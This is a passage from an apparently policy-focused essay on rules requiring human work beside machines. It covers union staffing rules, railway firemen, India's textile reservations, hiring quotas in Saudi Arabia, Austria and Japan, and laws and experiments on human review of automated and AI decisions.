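The New York branch's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo the enemy of recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages during the ban and then saw the royalties go into a fund for others. His policy made sense if the aim was to compensate players displaced by records, but recording musicians had good reason to object.

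Congress restricted union-run welfare funds in 1947, and Petrillo responded with a second ban that lasted most of 1948. The ban ended with a new fund under an independent trustee, which could pay musicians whether or not they belonged to the union. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*, the fund still helps pay for free concerts in Chicago. As in Britain, the payments lasted much longer than the attempt to restrict the machine.

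### Compelled hiring and the Lea Act

Petrillo's union also imposed something very close to a mandated human share. In 1937 and 1938 its contracts required radio stations to spend a minimum sum on musicians. From 1940 it instead required them to employ a minimum number, based mainly on what each station could afford. If a station refused, the union could stop well-known bands from playing on the network that supplied the station's programmes, then withdraw the network's own musicians, and finally call a strike. These methods worked on every network station where the union made a serious effort, though one in St Paul, Minnesota, held out for 11 months. The union had less success with independent stations, which relied more on records.

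Broadcasters also had to pay "standby" musicians when amateurs, non-union players or visiting bands performed. For example, when a naval band played at a naval training station's graduation in 1942, the union required the broadcaster to hire a union band as well.

The rule on FM radio failed more obviously. In October 1945 Petrillo ordered networks to employ a second crew of musicians if they broadcast the same programme on both AM and FM. The networks hired nobody and stopped sending musical programmes to their FM stations. Petrillo dropped the demand in January 1948. An employer can respond to a required human share by giving up the activity, and is most likely to when it earns little, as FM did then.

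A dispute that involved very few jobs turned Congress against the union. In 1942 Petrillo stopped a network from broadcasting concerts by about 160 young musicians at a summer camp in Interlochen, Michigan. The network replaced them with its own orchestra and hired no extra players. Leiter thinks the union gained almost nothing from this and lost much public sympathy.

In April 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, formally *An Act To amend title V of the Communications Act of 1934* (1946). The Act made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed or pay for services that nobody performed. The penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Petrillo tested the law at once by demanding that a Chicago station with three musicians hire three more. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1947, but a lower court acquitted Petrillo in 1948 because the government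 had proved neither that the extra musicians were unnecessary nor that he had coerced the station.

The union stopped collecting standby fees from radio, and in 1948 it agreed not to press the networks to make their affiliates hire more musicians. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round. They provided 2,450 steady jobs, worth $10.75 million a year. That was more than twice what the original recording fund ever paid out, so the hiring quotas had affected a much larger source of income than the levy did. Leiter reports that the number of staff musicians declined substantially after the Act. But the Act was not the only cause, since stations could play records for almost nothing and television was beginning to take radio's audience. By the time Congress (1980) repealed the ban on compelled hiring, in December 1980, live studio bands had long ceased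 to be a normal part of American radio.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal and tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1936 the firemen's union asked American railways to put a fireman on every locomotive, and in February 1937 most railways agreed.

The agreement cost the railways little when they signed it in 1937, because they had few diesels. That year they had 218 diesels in service and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to railway figures cited by Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), which President Reagan appointed to look into the dispute. Six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee owned no diesels at all. The agreement became expensive as diesels replaced steam.

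The 1937 agreement exempted locomotives with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels. According to Emergency Board No. 61's *PEB 061 Report*, the Pennsylvania Railroad was running three diesels without firemen in 1947, each with 88,000 pounds on its driving wheels. A 1950 agreement limited the exemption for small yard engines to those already in service by that June.

The rule requiring a fireman on each new diesel locomotive had little visible effect on how fast American railways replaced steam. They had switched completely to diesel by about 1960, since the savings on other costs made the change worthwhile even with a fireman in the cab.

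Railways began a serious effort to remove firemen from freight and yard engines in 1956. After a 13-month study, a presidential commission reported in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. Canada had already reached the same conclusion, and the union there had accepted it. American firemen refused to accept it, and by August 1963 the United States faced a national rail strike. Congress imposed compulsory arbitration for the first time in peacetime, according to Time.

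#### The 1963 award

Estimates of the number of firemen at stake range from 30,000 to 40,000. The arbitrators decided in November 1963 that railways could eliminate 90% of the jobs in freight and yard service. What happened to each fireman depended on his length of service:

| Years of service | Terms |
|---|---|
| Under two | Dismissal with severance pay |
| Two to ten | Could stay, unless the railway offered a comparable job with five years' guaranteed employment. Those who refused such a job could be dismissed with severance pay |
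| Over ten | Could stay until retirement |

(Firemen who had hardly worked in recent years had weaker rights.)

The award was supposed to cut jobs gradually. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would lose their jobs and that most of the others would stay until they retired, died, quit or moved to another post. But the jobs disappeared much faster. In *Bangor and Aroostock R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (1966), a federal court in Washington found that railways had reduced the number of firemen by about 18,000 in the little more than two years the award was in force. They had paid about $36 million in separation allowances, or $2,000 for each job removed. Only about 1,200 firemen had accepted other positions.

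That is roughly half the workforce, and retirement cannot explain much of the loss. Most of those who left probably took severance pay. The award protected the oldest workers well but did little for the youngest.

The court ruled that long-serving firemen would keep their protection after the award expired, and that railways did not have to fill vacancies. From then on, the remaining jobs mostly disappeared through retirement. A 1972 agreement turned the fireman's post into a training position for future engineers (train drivers). By 1985, about 5,000 of the jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs*.

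The union's one reasonable argument for keeping firemen was that engineers came from their ranks, so the job trained people for work the railways did need. Young directors had learned their trade on cheap British quota films in the same way. But a railway can train engineers without putting a fireman on every locomotive. Emergency Board No. 208 recommended ending the job by attrition and drawing new engineers mainly from brakemen and conductors. It credited the union's bargaining with preserving the positions for 22 years after arbitrators had found them unnecessary.

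### From firemen to two-person crews

The loss of firemen was part of a longer decline in crew sizes. The average American train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, usually an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railways now use one person.

In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, issued the first national rule on crew size. It requires at least two crew members on most trains. Smaller railways that had used one-person crews for at least two years can continue if they notify the agency and follow certain safety rules. Smaller railways can also start new one-person operations without approval if the train carries no hazardous materials. The largest railways need approval, and to get it they must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

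The agency had proposed a similar rule in 2016, after a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, but a court overturned the withdrawal. More than 98% of the roughly 13,500 comments on the new version supported it. Railways sued, but in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The panel was divided, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*.

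This rule protects workers on different grounds from the 1937 agreement, which gave firemen a right to the job whether or not anyone needed them. It requires a second crew member because a person can catch the engineer's mistakes, respond to an emergency or take over if the engineer falls ill. BLET, the engineers' union, welcomed the court's acceptance of this argument and wants permanent protection. Safety is easier to defend in court than jobs, but it is a weaker guarantee against automation, because the agency is supposed to let a railway remove the second crew member if the railway can show that software makes one person as safe as two.

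### India's reserved textiles

India's protection for hand weavers covered far more people than any rule for musicians or firemen. The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985 let the government reserve textiles for handlooms, making it illegal to produce them on power looms. The government initially reserved 22 kinds of article, including certain saris, dhotis, towels and bedsheets, and later reduced the list to 11. Power-loom owners challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993.

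A second rule required spinning mills to pack half of the yarn they sold domestically in hanks, the loose coils that hand weavers buy and can dye and wind themselves. Power looms use yarn on cones. The government reduced the required share to 40% in 2003 and 30% in 2019.

Power-loom owners got around both rules. Inspectors had to look for illegal cloth across huge numbers of small workshops, and buyers often cannot tell a machine-made copy from the real thing. Weavers in Varanasi have complained for years about Surat's power-loom imitations of their saris. Tax advantages gave power-loom owners a reason to buy hank yarn and rewind it onto cones, so a mill could meet its obligation in full without any of the yarn reaching a hand weaver.

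India's handloom censuses counted about 6.6 million weavers and related workers in 1995–96, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20, a fall of about 46% in 24 years. A trade whose workers are spread evenly across forty-year careers would lose 60% of them in that time if nobody new joined. Retirement alone could therefore have produced a decline this fast, though people surely also left for better-paid work while others joined.

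This does not show that the reservation determined the pace. Weavers also received subsidised yarn and credit, and many worked part-time at home in places with few other jobs. Some made cloth that power looms could not copy well. Because so much production was illegal, the reservation probably had less effect than its legal terms suggest. The case is better evidence that a large human workforce can survive beside cheaper machines for decades than that a law can cause this.

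### Current staffing rules

Several recent rules and proposals again require people beside machines, but they count people in different ways.

The contract that US dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 runs until 2030. It bars fully automated equipment and requires the union and employers to agree on staffing before a port introduces other new technology. The contract is closer to Petrillo's recording ban than to a quota because it restricts machines directly. It covers only the ports in the agreement, so cargo can move through others, though geography limits how much will.

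The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract set a minimum number of writers for many television series. Once a studio had ordered a series, it generally had to hire at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more. Series written by one person were exempt. The union's immediate concern was that studios were employing fewer writers for less time. The minimum would also apply if AI made a smaller team sufficient, but it does not ensure that the writers do most of the writing.

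Long Beach, California, adopted an ordinance in 2025 that requires large food and drug stores to assign one employee, with no other duties, to every three self-checkout machines. It also limits self-checkout to 15 items. Some supermarkets closed their self-checkout lanes in response. They still had to sell groceries and could use cashiers instead, whereas the FM networks gave up the music when Petrillo required a second crew.

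In *A people-first vision for the future of work*, Friedler, Booth and colleagues (2026) propose minimum staffing in schools and care work, along with licensing, training and better pay. They note that air traffic control and nuclear plants already have staffing minimums, and that many states limit the number of children per teacher in childcare and the early school years. They suggest that Congress could add minimums for some industries to federal labour law and have the Department of Labor enforce them. Workers could still use AI on their own terms. The proposal does not give ratios.

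A rule requiring a teacher for every 15 children would be more durable than one requiring an employee for every three machines, because the number of children in a school does not fall when software improves. If self-checkout machines become twice as fast, a shop needs half as many machines and therefore half as many attendants. The firemen's rule had the same weakness, because a railway that ran longer trains needed fewer locomotives and so fewer firemen. Parents may also want a human teacher for reasons that never applied to firemen, which would give the rule public support. The main obstacle is paying for the extra staff. Friedler and colleagues want the gains from AI to pay for them, so a government would have to collect and spend those gains for as long as the rule lasted.

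### Slower decline, but not always by retirement

None of the older rules stopped substitution. American railways replaced every steam locomotive while the firemen's agreement was in force, and the BBC's allowance of recorded music rose more than sevenfold in about thirty years. Restrictions on the machines themselves weakened first, while payments to workers and the jobs of people already employed lasted longer.

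Each rule's terms, and what public authorities would tolerate, determined how far it let a workforce shrink by retirement. Senior firemen could stay until they retired, and the job survived for at least 25 years after its original duties had gone. But about 18,000 firemen left in a little over two years, most of them too soon for retirement to explain it. American radio stations did not have to keep their studio musicians once forcing a station to hire became a crime. Needle time and the handloom reservation lasted for decades, but nobody knows how many jobs would have disappeared without them.

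The rules lasted longest where employers still needed the protected workers for something else. Record companies tolerated needle time because they needed session players, and railways tolerated firemen partly because a strike would have stopped every train. Public bodies still ended or weakened the rules because they decided that the protection cost too much or that the extra labour was unnecessary. Arbitrators reduced the number of firemen, Congress outlawed forced hiring in radio, and a competition inquiry ended needle time.

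A mandated human share would probably face the same judgement sooner, because AI can take over a task faster than railways could replace their locomotives. Railways took more than twenty years to switch to diesel, which gave many firemen time to finish their careers on steam engines. If AI made an occupation unnecessary in five years, a 30-year-old worker would need the rule to last another three decades. The firemen's rule came close to that for men with more than ten years' service but offered new recruits only severance pay.

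## What do hiring quotas do to firms and workers?

Hiring quotas for particular groups are easier to study than needle time or India's handloom reservation because they often apply above a fixed threshold, which lets researchers compare employers on either side. The best evidence comes from Saudi Arabia's quota for its own citizens and Austria's quota for disabled workers. Both seem to have created jobs for the protected group, but far fewer than the rules required.

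### Saudi Arabia's quota for citizens

In 2011 foreigners held about 90% of private-sector jobs outside the Saudi oil industry, while the official unemployment rate among Saudis in their early twenties was 40%. That June the government set firms quotas for Saudi workers under a programme called Nitaqat ("bands"). Each firm's quota depended on its industry and size, and firms with fewer than ten employees were exempt (Peck 2017, *Can Hiring Quotas Work?*). In a construction firm with 50 to 499 employees, for example, at least 6% of employees had to be Saudi.

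Within 38 weeks, firms below their quota lost the right to renew their foreign workers' visas, and firms above theirs could hire those workers away. The labour ministry checked each firm's staff every week against social security and visa records.

Suppose a construction firm has 94 foreign workers, so it needs six Saudis to reach the 6% threshold. If it has four, it must hire two more. The number it must hire falls by one for each additional Saudi it already employs, and stays at zero once it has six. Firms with slightly different numbers of Saudis should otherwise be much alike, so if the pattern of hiring changes abruptly at the threshold, the quota is the likely cause. Firms did not know the thresholds in advance, and Peck found no sign that they had arranged to be just above them.

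Firms near the quota threshold hired 0.24 Saudis for each additional one they needed to reach it. Other versions of the calculation give 0.23 to 0.43. These are net figures, because Peck counted a firm that closed as having lost all its Saudi employees.

Peck estimated the effect on the whole private sector by comparing firms below their quota with firms above it in the same industry and size group. The simplest comparison suggests that Nitaqat added 258,000 Saudi jobs at existing firms in 16 months, close to the ministry's claim of 250,000 in the first year. But firms with many more Saudis than they needed were losing them, probably because firms below the quota were hiring them away. After allowing for this, Peck's estimate falls to 63,000. Firms below the quota had needed another 307,000 Saudis to comply, so the quota created about one job for every five it required. New firms added an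 estimated 30,000 Saudi jobs.

The 63,000 estimate is imprecise. Its 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 57,000 jobs to a gain of 184,000, so the true ratio could be zero or as high as three in five. It seems fairly clear that counting new hires at the firms that had to comply greatly exaggerates the gain. Counting hires would also exaggerate the gain from a mandated human share if heavily automated companies met it by recruiting people from hospitals and schools.

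#### Closures and lost jobs

Peck estimates that Nitaqat caused about 11,000 firms to close, raising the closure rate over 16 months from 19% to 28%. Some of these firms may have survived, since a firm also disappeared from the data if it shrank below ten employees or registered under a new name. But Peck found no cluster of firms just under the ten-employee limit, so deliberate shrinking probably explains little of the increase.

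The extra closures were concentrated among the about three quarters of firms that had no Saudi employees when the programme began. Among firms that already employed at least one, being further below the quota did not noticeably raise the risk of closure. Hiring a first Saudi probably carried large fixed costs. The firm had to learn how to recruit Saudis, and if it hired a woman, the law required a separate workspace and entrance.

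A company that runs entirely on AI would have a similar problem, because it would have no managers, payroll or offices for its first human employees. That is a reason to require a human share before such companies are common. Companies founded afterwards could plan for the rule from the start, as new Saudi firms seem to have done. Firms that opened after Nitaqat began had a Saudi share almost five percentage points higher than those that opened in its first month.

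Nitaqat also left the firms it covered with about 862,000 fewer foreign workers than they would otherwise have had, or roughly nine for every Saudi job gained. Much of this happened because firms that missed their quota could not renew visas. Peck thinks fewer firms would have closed if the government had introduced the program more slowly.

This ratio is a poor guide to the effects of a human share. Nitaqat did most of its harm to foreign workers, whereas a company that met a human share by using less AI would not directly put anyone out of work. Job losses would come from companies that closed or cut back their whole business, including the work their employees did.

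#### Would the jobs outlast the quota?

*Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan, 2021) studied 1,255 Saudi exporters outside the oil industry. These were larger than most Saudi firms and probably better able to cope with a quota. Within a year, exporters below their quota had increased their Saudi staff by about 35% compared with exporters above it, and cut their foreign staff by about 15%. Their wage bill rose by about 9% even though they employed fewer people. They were also seven percentage points less likely to keep exporting, and those that continued exported about 14% less by value, although this last estimate is less certain.

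The effects lasted at least three years, which suggests that firms faced more than a one-off adjustment cost. The later results are harder to interpret because of other policies, including a charge on foreign workers that the government introduced in 2013.

Cortés predicts in *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force*, a research summary, that firms would probably replace many of their Saudi hires with foreigners if they could. The median Saudi in the private sector earned 3.3 times as much as the median foreigner in 2011, and the quota did not remove the reasons for that gap.

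The number of Saudi women in private-sector jobs rose from 56,000 in 2010 to 606,000 by the end of 2017. Miller, Peck and Seflek (2021), in *Missing Women, Integration Costs, and Big Push Policies*, attribute part of this rise to Nitaqat. Firms that needed many more Saudis to meet their quotas found it worth paying for the separate facilities that employing women required. Six months after a firm hired its first woman, women made up 26% of its new hires, the same as at similar firms that already employed both sexes. Miller and colleagues think firms could keep hiring women after the incentive ends, because they have already paid for the facilities.

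Both predictions could be right, since a temporary quota can get firms past a one-off cost but cannot remove a recurring one. The extra cost of employing a person instead of an AI system is mostly recurring. A company that had paid to set up a human office would still save money every month by closing it, so a mandated human share would probably have to be permanent to keep working.

### Employees who exist only on paper

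Some Saudi firms reportedly paid citizens a minimum wage just to register them as employees using their identity numbers. This is nominal employment, in which a person counts towards the quota without doing meaningful work.

From February 2013, a Saudi had to earn at least 3,000 riyals ($800) a month to count as a full employee, and one earning 1,500 riyals counted as half. This made it more expensive to register Saudis who did no work, but the state also paid up to half of a new Saudi employee's salary for two years. A firm that obtained the full subsidy for a fake employee would pay only 1,500 riyals a month. At the 6% quota for medium-sized construction firms, one such registration would cover almost 16 foreign workers, for less than 100 riyals ($27) each a month.

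It is hard to say how many firms did this. Miller and colleagues found that women who joined payrolls after Nitaqat began were as likely to go on to have active careers as women hired earlier. Someone who had merely lent out an identity number would be less likely to have such a career, so this is fairly good evidence against mass registration of women who never worked. It doesn't rule out firms hiring people and giving them little to do.

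In the first quarter of 2026, the Saudi ministry examined about 91,000 suspected cases and found 13,509 invalid employment relationships, which it removed from firms' Nitaqat counts (Gulf News' *Inspection teams conducted around 250,000 field visits to private firms*). The ministry estimates that 2.5 million Saudis work in the private sector (HSE Review's *A landmark year for Saudi labour market*), so the detected cases are about 0.5% of the total. The true figure must be higher, since inspectors miss some cases and the count covers only one quarter.

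Even that detection rate takes many inspections. About 132,000 inspections that quarter dealt with compliance with the Saudi quotas, including fake employment, 15 years after the programme began (KPMG, 2026). The United Arab Emirates, which has a similar quota for its citizens, found 377 fake jobs at 266 companies in the first half of 2026. It can fine a company up to 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000) for each one (The National, *UAE detects 377 fake Emiratisation cases at 266 private companies*, 2026).

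The Saudi government is nevertheless expanding its quotas. Since April 2026, any firm with at least three people in marketing and sales must fill 60% of those jobs with Saudis, and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development counts only Saudis who earn at least 5,500 riyals a month. The ministry credits a revised version of Nitaqat with helping to employ more than 550,000 Saudis in about three years, against a target of 340,000 (Arab News' *Nitaqat Al-Mutawar Program employs 550,000 Saudis in first phase, ministry says* (2026)). That total doesn't show how many would have found work anyway. During the 16 months that Peck studied, private-sector employment of Saudis rose by 462,000, and Nitaqat accounted for only about a fifth of the increase.

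### Disability quotas and levies

Austria requires firms to employ at least one disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers, and taxes those that do not. The obligation starts at 25 non-disabled workers, so a firm with 24 owes nothing. In *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?*, Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013) used this threshold to estimate that firms with 25 non-disabled workers employed about 0.04 more disabled workers than they would have without the tax, an increase of 12%.

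These figures imply that, without the levy, such firms would have employed about one disabled worker for every three firms. At least two thirds of the firms would have had none, so they would have needed to hire someone to comply. The levy created at most about 6 jobs for every 100 that these firms needed to add to comply, so most of them must have paid the levy instead of hiring.

The comparison could mislead if firms stay small to avoid the levy. If firms unwilling to hire disabled people stop growing at 24 employees, those that reach 25 will be the more willing ones, which would have employed more disabled people even without a levy. The 2009 working paper, *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*, describes this as an unlikely explanation for the result. The published version found that some firms adjust their size, but that the effect remains positive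 even under the most cautious assumptions.

The working paper by Lalive and colleagues also found that the levy had a strong effect at low-wage firms and a weak one at high-wage firms, because it was a flat charge for each missing worker. A flat levy on missing human workers would have a similar weakness. Suppose the levy is $1,000 a month and software can do a job for $500. A company would hire a person at $1,400, who costs only $900 more than the software, but it would pay the levy rather than hire someone at $4,000, who costs $3,500 more. The levy would therefore protect low-paid work best, and its effect would shrink if human wages rose or the software became cheaper. A government could respond by raising the levy or by spending the revenue directly on human workers.

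#### Japan's false counts and rented farms

Japan also combines a disability quota with a levy. Private firms with more than 100 employees owe 50,000 yen (a few hundred dollars) a month for each disabled worker they are short of the quota. Government bodies have their own quota but pay no levy, and for years they reported their figures with little outside checking.

In August 2018 the Japanese government admitted that 27 of 33 national bodies had overstated how many disabled people they employed the previous year. They had claimed about 6,900 disabled employees, but about half did not qualify. Some bodies had counted staff who had poor eyesight without their glasses. Disabled people made up about 1.2% of staff, compared with a reported 2.5% and a required 2.3%.

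The Saudi authorities found false registrations for about 0.5% of workers, while half of the Japanese government's count of disabled staff was false. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Saudi figure covers only cases that inspectors detected and the Japanese figure comes from a full review. But the Japanese bodies also had much more freedom to decide who counted, because they could classify their own staff without seeing a disability certificate. A company would have the same freedom under a human share if it could decide for itself which work counted as human.

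Some private Japanese firms comply by renting places on farms. A specialist company runs the farm and recruits disabled workers, and the client employs them and pays to use the site. The workers typically grow vegetables, which the client may give to its other staff. A labour ministry survey in 2022 and 2023 found that more than 1,000 companies employed over 6,500 people this way.

These are real jobs that pay wages, so they pass the tests of presence and income. They also employ people whom the companies might never have hired for their offices. But the workers have no part in the client's main business and could not affect it by stopping work. A bank could meet a mandated human share in the same way, by letting AI run the bank while its human employees grew lettuce. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify which work people must do as well as how many people a company must employ.

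### India's products for small firms

From 1967, India reserved certain manufactured goods for small firms, defined by their investment in plant and machinery. The list eventually covered more than 800 products. Unlike the handloom reservation, this policy did not require production by hand. Its supporters expected small firms to employ more people than large ones for the same investment.

The government removed most products from the list between the late 1990s and 2008. Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In with the Big, Out with the Small*, used the different removal dates to measure the effects, and compared districts by how exposed they were to the changes. Employment and wages grew faster in more exposed districts. New firms drove the growth, along with existing firms that the size limit had held back. Martin and colleagues also tested products that stayed on the list, to check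 that the results did not just reflect general growth.

The reservation therefore seems to have reduced total employment. Not everyone necessarily gained from its removal, since small workshops then had to compete with much larger factories. A government that looked only at employment in those workshops would have missed the jobs that the reservation kept larger firms from creating.

Removing a human share might not have the same benefit. Indian firms had to hire people to grow, while a company that runs on AI could grow by renting more computing power. The Indian result is a better argument against limits on company size than against requirements to employ people.

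A human share could still create such a limit by accident if it exempted small employers, as the Austrian quota does and Nitaqat did until 2014. An exemption for companies with fewer than ten employees would leave out the most automated companies, since a company with five employees and thousands of AI agents would count as small. Defining small companies by revenue would avoid this.

### Estimating the effect of a human share

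Suppose a government required companies to employ 100,000 more people. If companies responded as Saudi firms did, the rule would create about 20,000 jobs at existing companies. If they could pay a levy like Austria's instead, it would create 6,000 at most. The share of those workers who did no useful work could be below 1% if an independent agency checked every employee against tax records, or as high as half if companies certified themselves.

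A levy that created few jobs would not necessarily be worse than a strict quota. Companies would owe the levy for about 94,000 workers they did not hire, and that money could pay for human work elsewhere. A penalty as severe as Saudi Arabia's would raise less money and probably force more companies to close.

These estimates are probably too optimistic about hiring. The quotas in Saudi Arabia, Austria and India moved work from some people to others who could also do it. Many of the Saudi hires lacked experience, but Peck expects the quota to cost less over time as Saudis gain experience and become more valuable to employers. A human share would protect people in jobs that machines may do better, and experience might not close the gap if the machines improve faster. The quota would then cost companies more each year, giving them more reason to pay the levy, register people who do no work,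 or move to a country without the rule.

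## Does requiring a human in a decision give humans a say in it?

Hiring quotas count only the people on a payroll, so a company can meet its quota while machines make every important decision. A law can protect human decision-making more directly by requiring a person to review each decision a machine makes, or by reserving seats for people in the body that sets policy. Most laws on AI rely on review. There is clearer evidence that reserved seats change outcomes, but it comes from seats reserved for women in Indian village politics rather than from people working beside machines.

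### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has given explicit consent, a contract makes the processing necessary, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Britain kept the article after Brexit but has since replaced it with its own rules, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

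Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many of the systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

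Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

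Neither article sets a minimum human share. Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at every decision, and Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

### Can people do the job these laws give them?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen relied on officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. All of them depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that most research suggests they can't. People often follow bad advice, and when they reject advice, they tend to reject it in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example,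 judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt the algorithm, add an official to approve its output, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

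Some of Green's evidence is less discouraging if the concern is whether people keep influence, rather than whether they use it well. American judges regularly overrode risk-assessment tools that recommended releasing defendants before trial, so they detained more people, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green reasonably counts this as a failure of oversight, but the judges did have influence, because those defendants would have gone free if they had followed the tool. Kentucky judges adjusted to a tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back, according to research by Stevenson described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

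A human share that preserves influence could therefore make decisions worse, which would give governments a good reason to abolish it.

### Recent experiments on reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored each participant on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

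Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also rejected correct figures. In one table, 79% of participants marked the AI's correct figure wrong. Seeing why it was correct took some knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity. Overall, participants were right about two thirds of the time, compared with 57% for someone who rejected every figure without reading the tables.

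These participants had little at stake, since they earned £1.95 for the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. It found much weaker signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or none, in studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field.

Still, professionals do not always do better. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that was not. The professionals were just as likely to follow either, according to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025). They therefore did little to protect applicants from the unfair system, and their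 own biases also affected their choices.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, found more benefit from review. It scored gender fairness, with higher scores being better. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen from them. Recruiters who searched by hand without seeing the recommendations scored 0.813, so review removed most of the gap between the AI and unaided recruiters. Choices were fairest when recruiters looked through the recommendations first and then also searched by hand.

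### The Los Angeles court

People also review badly when no AI is involved. If a creditor sues someone over a debt and gets no response, it can ask for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of 188 cases where the court had granted it. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects this serious, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked.

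The researchers then trained 66 law students to review similar cases, giving them a checklist and up to ten minutes for each. In half of the reviews, an AI assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Students rejected nine of the eleven cases with the most serious defects when they had the assistant, compared with eight when they didn't. They also wrongly rejected 9% of valid cases with the assistant, compared with 18% without it. Across all requirements, students with the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

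The difference between eight cases and nine is too small to mean much. The difference between the students and the court is more striking, since the students were beginners and the court's staff often have months of experience. The students' extra time and explicit checklist probably explain much of it, though students in an experiment may also be more willing to reject a case than staff whose court rarely rejects one.

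### How many decisions can one person review?

If a company assigns one person to review 1,000 machine decisions in an eight-hour day without breaks, that person has 28.8 seconds for each. Participants in the emissions experiment took an average of 48 seconds to check one number, even after they had got used to the task.

If the machine makes ten times as many decisions and the company doesn't hire anyone else, the reviewer has 2.9 seconds for each, which is enough to click a button but not to read a file. To keep the time per decision constant, the company would need ten times as many reviewers.

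| Time per decision | Reviewers for 1,000 decisions a day | Reviewers for 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| 4 minutes (Los Angeles court staff) | 9 | 84 |
| 14.1 minutes (the researchers' own audit) | 30 | 294 |

A 14-minute review costs about $9 at the $40 hourly wage from the earlier insurance example, while the machine's decision costs fifty cents. Shortening the review would save the company most of the cost of the whole process, and a law that requires only a person's approval would allow it.

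AI can also help the reviewers, but a 26% time saving lets each person handle only about 35% more cases, far short of a tenfold increase.

The company could instead have one person review a random tenth of the 10,000 decisions, at 28.8 seconds each. Even if that person caught 80% of the errors in the sample, 92% of all errors would get through. Reviewing the decisions with the lowest software confidence scores should catch more errors, but no person would see the mistakes the software made with high confidence. In either case, the other 9,000 decisions would be solely automated, and Article 22 restricts such decisions if they have serious effects.

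A law could prevent this by requiring a person to spend a minimum amount of time on each decision. Human work would then grow with the number of machine decisions, as it would under a binding human share. The cost would also grow, which would increase the pressure to repeal the rule.

### Reserved seats in Indian villages

A body that sets policy needs no more time to write a rule for 10,000 decisions than for 1,000. Reserving seats for humans on such a body could therefore preserve human influence while taking much less of people's time than reviewing decisions, if the people in those seats can affect what the body does.

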